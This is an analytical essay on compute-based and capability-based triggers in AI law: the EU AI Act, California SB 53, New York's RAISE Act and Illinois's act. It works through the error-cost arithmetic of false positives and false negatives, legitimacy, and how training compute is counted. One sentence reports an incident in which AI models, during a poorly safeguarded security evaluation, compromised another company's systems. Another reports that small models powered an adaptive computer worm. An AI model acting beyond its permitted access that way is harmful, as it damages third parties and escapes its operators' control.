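# Proxy triggers for preemptive AI restrictions: error costs and legitimacy

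## What a proxy trigger is and which AI rules use one

A proxy trigger is a rule that imposes a duty or restriction when a measurable stand-in for a danger crosses a threshold, before any harm has occurred. In artificial intelligence, the stand-in is usually the amount of computation used to train a model, though lawmakers and officials have also used scores on capability tests and facts about the developer, such as its revenue. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

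A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with decimal points, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. A machine that performed a billion billion FLOPs every second would need about four months to reach 10^25.

This short rule contains all the parts that a trigger can have. Systemic risk is the target, the danger the rule is meant to address. Training compute is the proxy, which officials can count when they can't measure the danger, and 10^25 is the cut-off. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists four duties for the provider as the consequence of crossing it: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents, and keep the model secure. The provider can also challenge the result. Under the European Commission's text of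 *Article 52*, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. That makes the rule a rebuttable presumption, an assumption that holds until the affected party shows it to be wrong. The last part is revision. The Commission can change the cut-off by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and in May 2026 it listed the number as under review.

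Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model* that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Compute is therefore a proxy for being near the front of the field, which is itself a proxy for danger, and either proxy can be wrong. The bar set by this definition also rises whenever the leading models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

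### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive occurs when the trigger catches a harmless model, such as a mediocre one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A false negative occurs when a dangerous model stays under the threshold. The error cost of a false positive falls mostly on the developer and would-be users, and that of a false negative on whoever the model harms.

How often a trigger is wrong depends partly on the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous. Suppose two models in a hundred are dangerous, and a trigger catches both along with eighteen false positives. Its predictive value, the share of caught models that are dangerous, is 10 percent. Nobody has a count of past cases for the catastrophes that AI laws name, so any estimate of their base rate is a judgment.

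The EU rule provides a way to correct each kind of error. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless and should be exempt, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has neither provision. It covers models above 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and gives developers no procedure for showing that a particular model is safe. It also gives officials no power to add a smaller model. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

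### Why lawmakers use proxies

The alternative is to regulate the danger itself by telling developers not to release dangerous models and letting a court or an agency decide which ones were dangerous. Lawyers call that kind of law a standard, and a numerical line a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides how fast is too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a judge decides that afterwards. Rules take more work to make well, since someone has to gather the information in advance, but less work to follow and apply, so they are worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

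This argument gives less support to a compute cut-off than one might expect. Drivers make millions of trips a day, whereas only dozens of models come anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could in principle examine each one. A legislature can also pick a number without doing the research Kaplow had in mind, but the resulting rule will probably be crude. The better argument from his analysis is that a compute cut-off lets developers predict whether the law will apply. Before spending heavily on a training run, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, but can't easily predict how dangerous a court will later judge the model to be.

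SB 53 comes close to writing that argument into law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that set the law's scope. In doing so, it must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the developer holds the records.

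The law could make developers pay for the harm their models cause instead of restricting the models beforehand. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches on four points. Liability works better where firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to run because the legal system has to act only when harm occurs. Regulation beforehand works better where a firm could not pay for the harm or might never be sued.

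Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability, but the harms could exceed what a firm can pay, which favors regulation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. It calls a developer "large" if its yearly revenue is above $500 million. A firm just over that line takes in, each year, about half of the smallest property loss that would count as a catastrophe. Revenue is not the same as assets or insurance cover, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. Many of the duties that AI triggers impose are duties to disclose, which partly addresses Shavell's point about knowledge, because a regulator that knows too little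 to prescribe safety measures can still require the developer to publish its own.

Any rule will misfire in some cases. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), used the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban keeps out well-behaved dogs and lets in badly behaved children, because "dog" only roughly matches "source of annoyance". The owner could let staff make an exception whenever the ban fails to serve its purpose, but then they would be applying the purpose instead of the ban. On this view, the Commission can correct errors by accepting providers' rebuttals, but the more readily it accepts them, the closer it comes to judging every model on its merits, which the numerical threshold was meant to avoid. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that the drafters wanted few rebuttals to succeed.

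Kaplow offered a partial reply to this sort of worry. He argued that a rule fits poorly because it is simple, and that a legislature can improve the fit by adding conditions, though these make the rule harder to apply. The American states have added a condition, but it has little to do with danger.

### Triggers in force or on the way

All three state laws apply some duties to any developer above 10^26 operations and reserve the heavier ones for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier tier therefore has a combined trigger, which applies only when several conditions are met together. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General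 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, uses the same two cut-offs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit.

The federal government has chosen a different proxy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a June 2026 executive order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

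| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Proxy and cut-off | What crossing the line sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; upper tier adds revenue above $500 million | Both tiers: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Upper tier: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments |
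| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Upper tier: no developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a filed disclosure statement |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Same as California | Upper tier: filed disclosure statement, published safety framework, yearly independent audit |
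| Federal "covered frontier model" framework | Ordered June 2026; voluntary | Results on classified cyber tests; the order itself gives no cut-off | An opportunity to give the government up to 30 days' early access |

The federal framework is not strictly a proxy trigger, since crossing its threshold creates no obligations. Latham & Watkins stresses that it is not a licensing regime. It is included here with the others because it measures capability directly, and because the government has also used binding powers over advanced models, including an export control directive that same month.

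SB 53 applies to some developers below the revenue line, although CSIS read it as covering only those above. A start-up with little revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It faces no civil penalty for failing to do so, because in all three states that penalty applies only to large developers. The revenue condition therefore determines who can be fined as well as who has the heavier duties.

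Law firms disagree about whether the state laws form a common standard. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a de facto national standard. The second reading describes the triggers better, because the laws use identical cut-offs and differ in what follows from meeting them. Congress may yet make this arrangement federal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 that would build on the three states' laws. A pending Michigan bill uses spending as its trigger instead. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for all their models in the past year.

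The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and covers many more models, though the counts are uncertain. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26. Rijo cites an Epoch count of 33 models at or above 10^25 as of June 2025. The earlier count should not be the larger one, and neither work explains the discrepancy; perhaps they draw on different lists. Three is probably too low, because the list (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) includes nothing from Anthropic or Google, and developers seldom publish their compute.

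### Legitimacy as four questions

Developers or the public could have good reason to reject a trigger even if it sorts models fairly well. Whether it is legitimate depends on who had the authority to set it, whether the reasons for it are public, whether the burden it imposes is proportionate to the evidence behind it, and whether those it covers can contest the decision.

Elected legislatures set the thresholds in Europe and in the three states, but they kept different amounts of control over them. The Commission can amend the European threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature. Under an early draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but could not have covered them until the legislature passed a new law. CSIS judged that procedure slower and more democratic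 than the Commission's power to designate. The federal order lets executive officials set the threshold.

Those officials set it in a classified process, so outsiders cannot check their reasoning. There may be good security reasons for this, since a published cyber test could help an attacker or let developers train for it. Even when a threshold is set in a public statute, the reasons for it can be missing. SB 53 opens with a page of findings about the risks and benefits of AI, but none of them explains why the threshold is 10^26 rather than ten times lower or higher.

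How good the evidence has to be depends on what the trigger does. A rough proxy is enough to justify asking a small developer for a transparency report under SB 53, which consists of items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not be enough to justify keeping a model off the market, because a false positive could deprive the developer of its main product and its customers of a useful one.

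Europe and the American states differ most on whether a developer can contest the decision. In the EU, a provider can dispute the inference from compute to danger. New York allows a hearing before its regulator fines a developer for a missing disclosure statement, but the hearing would presumably be about whether the developer had to file and whether it did, since neither depends on how dangerous the model is. A company with a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can comply or lobby the legislature to change the threshold.

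## Weighing false positives against false negatives

Whether lawmakers should put that company to the trouble depends on how likely a model above the threshold is to be dangerous, and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model the trigger catches is dangerous, which is the same thing as the trigger's predictive value. Let B be the net benefit of restricting a dangerous model, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting a caught model gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing when

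pB > (1 − p)C

or, after rearranging,

p > C / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the required probability, and it depends only on the ratio of B to C. If the gain from restricting a dangerous model is 99 times the loss from restricting a harmless one, a 1 percent chance of danger is enough to justify a restriction. If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of danger has to be above 50 percent.

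Both quantities depend on what the restriction does, so a rough proxy can justify a filing requirement but not a ban. B is the harm the restriction prevents, which may be a small part of the harm the model could do. A duty to file a safety document will only occasionally lead a developer to find and fix a dangerous flaw, whereas a ban removes the model altogether.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 4 are dangerous. A trigger flags 3 of those 4, along with 10 percent of the 196 harmless models, or about 20. About 13 percent of the 23 or so flagged models are therefore dangerous. Most flagged models are harmless, even though the trigger flags only 10 percent of harmless models, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1.

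Suppose that crossing the line requires a developer to file a document, with C at $1 million and B at $100 million. The required probability is about 1 percent, which the trigger's 13 percent easily exceeds. If crossing the line instead leads to a ban, with C at $1 billion and B at $2 billion, the required probability rises to one third, and 13 percent is far too low. The ban would prevent $6 billion of harm and cost almost $20 billion. B would have to exceed about $6.5 billion for the ban's benefits to outweigh its costs.

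A low cost of filing is plausible for the biggest developers but less so for smaller companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they couldn't manage even a light audit.

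When harmful conduct is rare, even a fairly accurate legal system can condemn more beneficial conduct than harmful conduct. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) gives the example of tying, where a firm sells one product only to customers who also take another. If 5 percent of tying arrangements are harmful and the legal system errs 10 percent of the time, it will condemn about two beneficial arrangements for every harmful one. Easterbrook suspected that the real error rate was higher, since appeals courts had reversed 17.3 percent of civil antitrust cases in 1983 on legal grounds alone.

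### Moving the cut-off

The formula covers only the models that the trigger catches, so it leaves out the fourth dangerous model, which the trigger missed. A lower cut-off might catch that model too but would also catch more harmless ones, and a higher cut-off would do the reverse. The table adds two more invented cut-offs to the example and keeps the same values of B and C.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models caught, of 4 | Harmless models caught, of 196 | Predictive value | Net value of filing duty | Net value of ban |
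|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2 | about 4 (2%) | 34% | +$196 million | +$0.1 billion |
| Middle | 3 | about 20 (10%) | 13% | +$280 million | −$14 billion |
| Lower | 4 | about 59 (30%) | 6% | +$341 million | −$51 billion |

The filing duty does best at the lowest cut-off, and the ban breaks even only at the highest. A law that attaches both light and heavy consequences to a single number will therefore set the wrong cut-off for at least one of them. The two tiers in the American state laws don't solve this, because they differ in revenue, not compute.

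The formula should be applied to the models that a lower cut-off would add, not to all the models it would catch. Moving from the middle cut-off to the lower one adds one dangerous model and about 39 harmless ones, so 2.5 percent of the added models are dangerous, compared with 6 percent of all the models caught. If a duty had a required probability of 4 percent, moving to the lower cut-off would be a mistake, even though the average for all the models caught is above 4 percent.

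### Adding a second test

Officials can use the proxy as a low-effort filter, then look more closely at the models it catches before acting. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, similarly calls compute thresholds a "useful pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable.

Suppose the second test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones, and costs $5 million per model. When officials apply it to the 23 models above the middle cut-off, it flags on average 2.7 dangerous models and 1 harmless one. The predictive value rises from 13 to 73 percent. Banning only the flagged models would produce a net benefit of about $4.3 billion after the cost of testing, while banning all 23 without the second test would produce a net loss of $14 billion.

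The second test would not have been good enough by itself. If officials ran it on all 200 models, it would flag 3.6 dangerous ones and almost 10 harmless ones, for a predictive value of 27 percent, still below one third. Testing would cost $1 billion. The filter helps because it raises the share of dangerous models from 2 percent to 13 percent before the expensive test begins. The second test also makes the choice of the first cut-off matter less. At the lower cut-off, adding the second test would turn the ban's $51 billion loss into a gain of about $4 billion.

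Easterbrook wanted courts to work in a similar way. He proposed five filters, starting with whether the accused firm had any real power over prices. Only cases that passed all five would go to a full inquiry. One television manufacturer had spent more than a decade in litigation even though it made about 5 percent of the sets sold in America and had over a hundred rivals. He argued that checking its market share could have ended the case at the start.

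The arithmetic has two weaknesses. A dangerous model below the first cut-off never reaches the second test, so it escapes however good that test is. The calculation also assumes that errors at the two stages are unrelated. A large, harmless model that knows a lot of biology might cross a compute threshold and also score highly on a test for help with biological weapons, so the second stage might remove fewer false positives than the example suggests.

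Real tests are also stronger evidence when they find alarming behavior than when they find none. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluations often miss problems, and the worst behavior testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. If the second test caught half of the dangerous models instead of 90 percent, banning the flagged ones would still be worthwhile, but the other half would escape the ban. That is a reason to keep the light filing duty on every model above the line, including those that pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests "triaging", in which regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models, though it warns that some errors will remain.

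### Which mistakes correct themselves

The values of B and C have been arbitrary so far. Much of the disagreement over preemptive rules is about their relative size, and antitrust lawyers have debated a version of this question for forty years.

Easterbrook thought courts should lean towards permission. He argued that most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so a practice a judge doesn't understand is probably harmless. If a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, high prices will eventually attract competitors, but nothing comparable removes a mistaken Supreme Court precedent. He added that a useful practice lowers the cost of every unit a firm makes, while a monopoly causes loss only to the extent that it reduces output.

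He also argued that mistaken prohibitions last because, once a court has condemned a practice, firms accused of it tend to deny that they did it instead of explaining why it is useful, so judges don't hear the evidence that might change their minds. He still supported a blanket ban on agreements between rivals that do nothing except fix prices, because almost all of them are harmful. In the formula, p is then high enough to justify a ban even when C is large.

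If a law keeps a class of AI models off the market, nobody can build a record of using them safely, and the lack of a record could then seem like a reason for caution. This worry may be greater for new technology. Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, argue that false positives are more likely and more harmful when the conduct is innovative, because economists and courts have tended to suspect that unfamiliar business practices are monopolistic.

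The EU's threshold gives this worry some support. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Bertuzzi also wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Unless danger spreads as quickly as compute does, a fixed cut-off will catch a growing number of ordinary models.

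Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, doubts that mistaken prohibitions outlast mistaken permissions. The Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one bad antitrust precedent and ten to overrule another. Cartels typically survive about that long before enforcers break them up, and would presumably last longer if enforcers left them alone. Courts can also narrow a precedent without overruling it, and legislatures can override it. Baker cites a count of 275 Supreme Court decisions that Congress overrode between 1967 and 2011. He accepts weighing error costs as a neutral method but objects to the assumptions about markets and courts that Easterbrook's followers use when applying it.

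Easterbrook's argument fits AI products that serve their own users badly much better than it fits the catastrophes that SB 53 names. When officials wrongly permit a monopoly, competition can correct the mistake because the victims are customers who can buy elsewhere. If officials wrongly permit a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the victims are bystanders, who can't protect themselves by switching to a rival developer's safer model.

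Baker also points out that errors change the behavior of people who never appear before a court. If the penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant were ruinous, everyone would obey, so no cases would arise and no court would make a mistake, but a doctor on the way to save a life would park farther away and arrive late. If the city stopped enforcing the rule, courts would make no mistakes either, but parked cars would block the hydrants. A tally of harmless models above a threshold also leaves out changes in behavior: the models that developers decided not to train because of the law, which belong in C, and the extra care they took because they expected scrutiny, which belongs in B.

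False positives can weaken deterrence, since a firm that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to be careful. This objection applies to a compute trigger because safety work doesn't lower a model's FLOP count. Developers can benefit from being careful only at a later stage, through a rebuttal or a second test.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The precautionary argument starts with cases where correcting a mistake later would be no use. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two principles for such cases. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, by accepting some losses now to keep the ability to act once they know more. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it.

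Suppose that officials in the worked example keep the option of deciding later by holding each caught model for a few months of testing instead of banning it. Suppose also that the delay costs $50 million for a harmless model and that the testing finds the dangerous ones in time. B is still $2 billion, but the required probability falls from 33 percent to about 2.4 percent, so the trigger that was too crude for a ban is good enough for a delay. Irreversibility is thus a better argument for temporary restrictions than for permanent ones, provided that the testing is informative. Otherwise the delay costs money without improving the final decision.

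Catastrophic harm is harder to handle because a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the restriction costs $1 billion, the required probability of disaster is only 0.1 percent. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle, on which a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. He rejected the strong version because it gives regulators no direction. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids risky action would also forbid the regulation. For example, if a restriction delays a model that would have helped to find a medicine, the resulting deaths are as irreversible as any that the restriction prevents.

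A regulator can keep B within bounds by counting only the harm that the restriction would avert. If a comparable model is freely available elsewhere, restricting this one averts very little harm, however terrible the scenario. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would give regulators a better idea of the damage without past disasters to count, though they would still need to judge how likely the damage is.

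Setting a minimum level of harm also leaves open how probable that harm is. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which the developer Anthropic proposed blocking models only if they threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If blocking a model averted exactly $1 billion of damage, and wrongly blocking one cost as much, the probability of harm would have to be at least one half to justify blocking. The draft's minimum makes it more likely that B, the harm averted, is large, but p, the probability of that harm, could still be above or below one half.

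### Estimating the odds from few cases

AI regulators have very few models from which to estimate how often a trigger is wrong, whereas a bank can use millions of transactions to estimate the error rate of its fraud alerts. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios giving 10 and 80. Outsiders can't even be sure how many models already exceed a threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI placed 33 models above the European threshold and listed another 22 that were probably below it but could not be ruled out.

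Suppose that 30 models are released and none causes a catastrophe. If each model had an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, there would be no catastrophe about 4 percent of the time. If the chance were 1 percent, there would be none about 74 percent of the time. Thirty uneventful releases are therefore fairly good evidence against a rate of 10 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 percent, the probability required for the filing duty. Ruling out 1 percent with similar confidence would take about 300 uneventful releases, and by then the early models would provide little evidence about the newest ones.

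Even this is too generous, because models are not independent cases. Developers use similar methods and data, and testers run similar tests, so a flaw they miss in one model is probably one they have missed in others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from the summer of 2026. OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had noticed or disclosed before.

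Statisticians correct for correlation between cases by calculating an effective sample size. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, the n cases together carry about as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. For 30 models with a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about three.

Correlated errors can also do more harm than isolated ones. If a trigger wrongly holds back one model, its users can switch to another, but they can't if the same mistake holds back every leading model at once. The formula treats C as a fixed amount per model, so it would understate the harm in this case. The harm from missed dangers can grow in the same way if several widely used models share one overlooked flaw.

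*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm. It recommends drawing on simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harms, and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Despite the disagreement, the formula can be used to calculate how probable harm must be to justify a measure, and that figure can then be compared with the range of reasonable estimates. If those estimates ran from 2 to 20 percent, everyone could support the filing duty in the example and nobody could support the ban. The disagreement would matter only for measures whose required probability fell within that range.

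Duties that impose little burden can also produce evidence, which helps when p is uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench bad policies and late action may leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a partial solution because the disclosures will inform later rules. Adding a term V for the value of what officials learn from each caught model changes the condition to pB + V > (1 − p)C. Harmless models supply information too, so a false positive has some benefit. If V is as large as C, the condition holds for any p above zero, but V is zero if nobody reads the filings.

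In this way, officials learn mostly about the models the trigger catches. To find out how many dangerous models it misses, they or others have to examine models below the cut-off, where the law requires little or nothing. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices.

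## Training compute as the trigger

In Europe, California, New York and Illinois, a model's training compute determines which side of the cut-off it falls on, so much depends on how developers count it. They can estimate the figure before training starts from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the numerical values that training adjusts, and its training tokens, the words and word fragments it learns from. For many large language models,

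C ≈ 6PD

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

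which is nearly twice the European threshold and less than a fifth of the American one.

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also let developers estimate compute from their hardware. To do this, developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that rate. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take about six weeks to reach 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have passed 10^25.

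### What counts towards the European total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The exceptions are large, however.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run on a large body of data (pretraining) | Training a stronger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| Fine-tuning and other later training that updates the model's parameters | Training separate models that score the new model's answers (reward models) |
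| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it generated them with a private model, it can leave out the far larger amount of compute used to train that model.

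Developers should estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that the model will cross the threshold. They must also keep counting compute afterwards, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that starts below 10^25 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold later, even after its release.

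Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the model above. If the model is one with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The European Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission calls the one-third threshold high and expects most fine-tuning to stay below it.

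### The case for compute

In the classic defense of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors on new text fall predictably as training compute rises. Models that predict better tend to be more capable in general. More capable models could do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on them, which makes their failures more serious.

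Compute also has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before paying for it, and calculating the figure takes almost no effort. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies.

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, then base the choice of safeguards on the test results rather than on the threshold alone. They accept precautionary safeguards at the threshold as long as regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary. This is the two-stage design from the worked example.

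Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, adds that without compute thresholds, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford. The article relied on the observation, reasonable at the time, that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

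Checking a developer's training compute from outside has proved harder in practice than in principle. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both the EU and the now-revoked American order of 2023 relied on developers' self-reported figures. Cloud billing records are the most readily available check, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records leave out chips that a developer owns. Software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

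Outsiders without such records have to estimate training compute from a model's performance. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### How capability has drifted away from compute

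The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore ways of getting more out of a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the regulations that use them. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate a much looser correlation between compute and risk than one used to impose a ban. Evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker's view of this relationship, but whether it is now too loose even for a filter remains an open question.

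Better training methods are the oldest reason for the drift. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast they improve. In one, the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and in others, efficiency improves about threefold or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, below even the European threshold.

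These rates are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates range from several-fold to perhaps tenfold or more a year, and changing the statistical assumptions can move some of them by almost a factor of ten. The source of the gains is also unclear. The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs and datasets typical of different years. In these experiments, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest experiment used a millionth of the compute at the European threshold, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

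*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as the training run gets bigger. This finding favors compute thresholds because, if it is right, a developer with little compute gets only a small part of the benefit, and dangerous capabilities will spread to small models more slowly than the headline rates of efficiency improvement imply.

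Progress may also be speeding up. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The loss figures alone can't separate the effect of bigger training runs, which would show up in a FLOP count, from that of better methods and data, which would not.

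### Training after pretraining

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Excluding fine-tuning made little difference to the total in 2024. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. They acknowledged that later improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but said that scaling laws gave no basis for including them.

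Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In a 2025 analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o this kind of training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have brought almost no improvement. Some of o1's gain came from thinking for longer before it answered.

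A FLOP of reinforcement learning can add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, but the European total counts them equally. This matters even more for the one-third rule. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised a base model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent using about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. A company that did this to someone else's model would stay under one third, so it would not presumptively take on a provider's duties.

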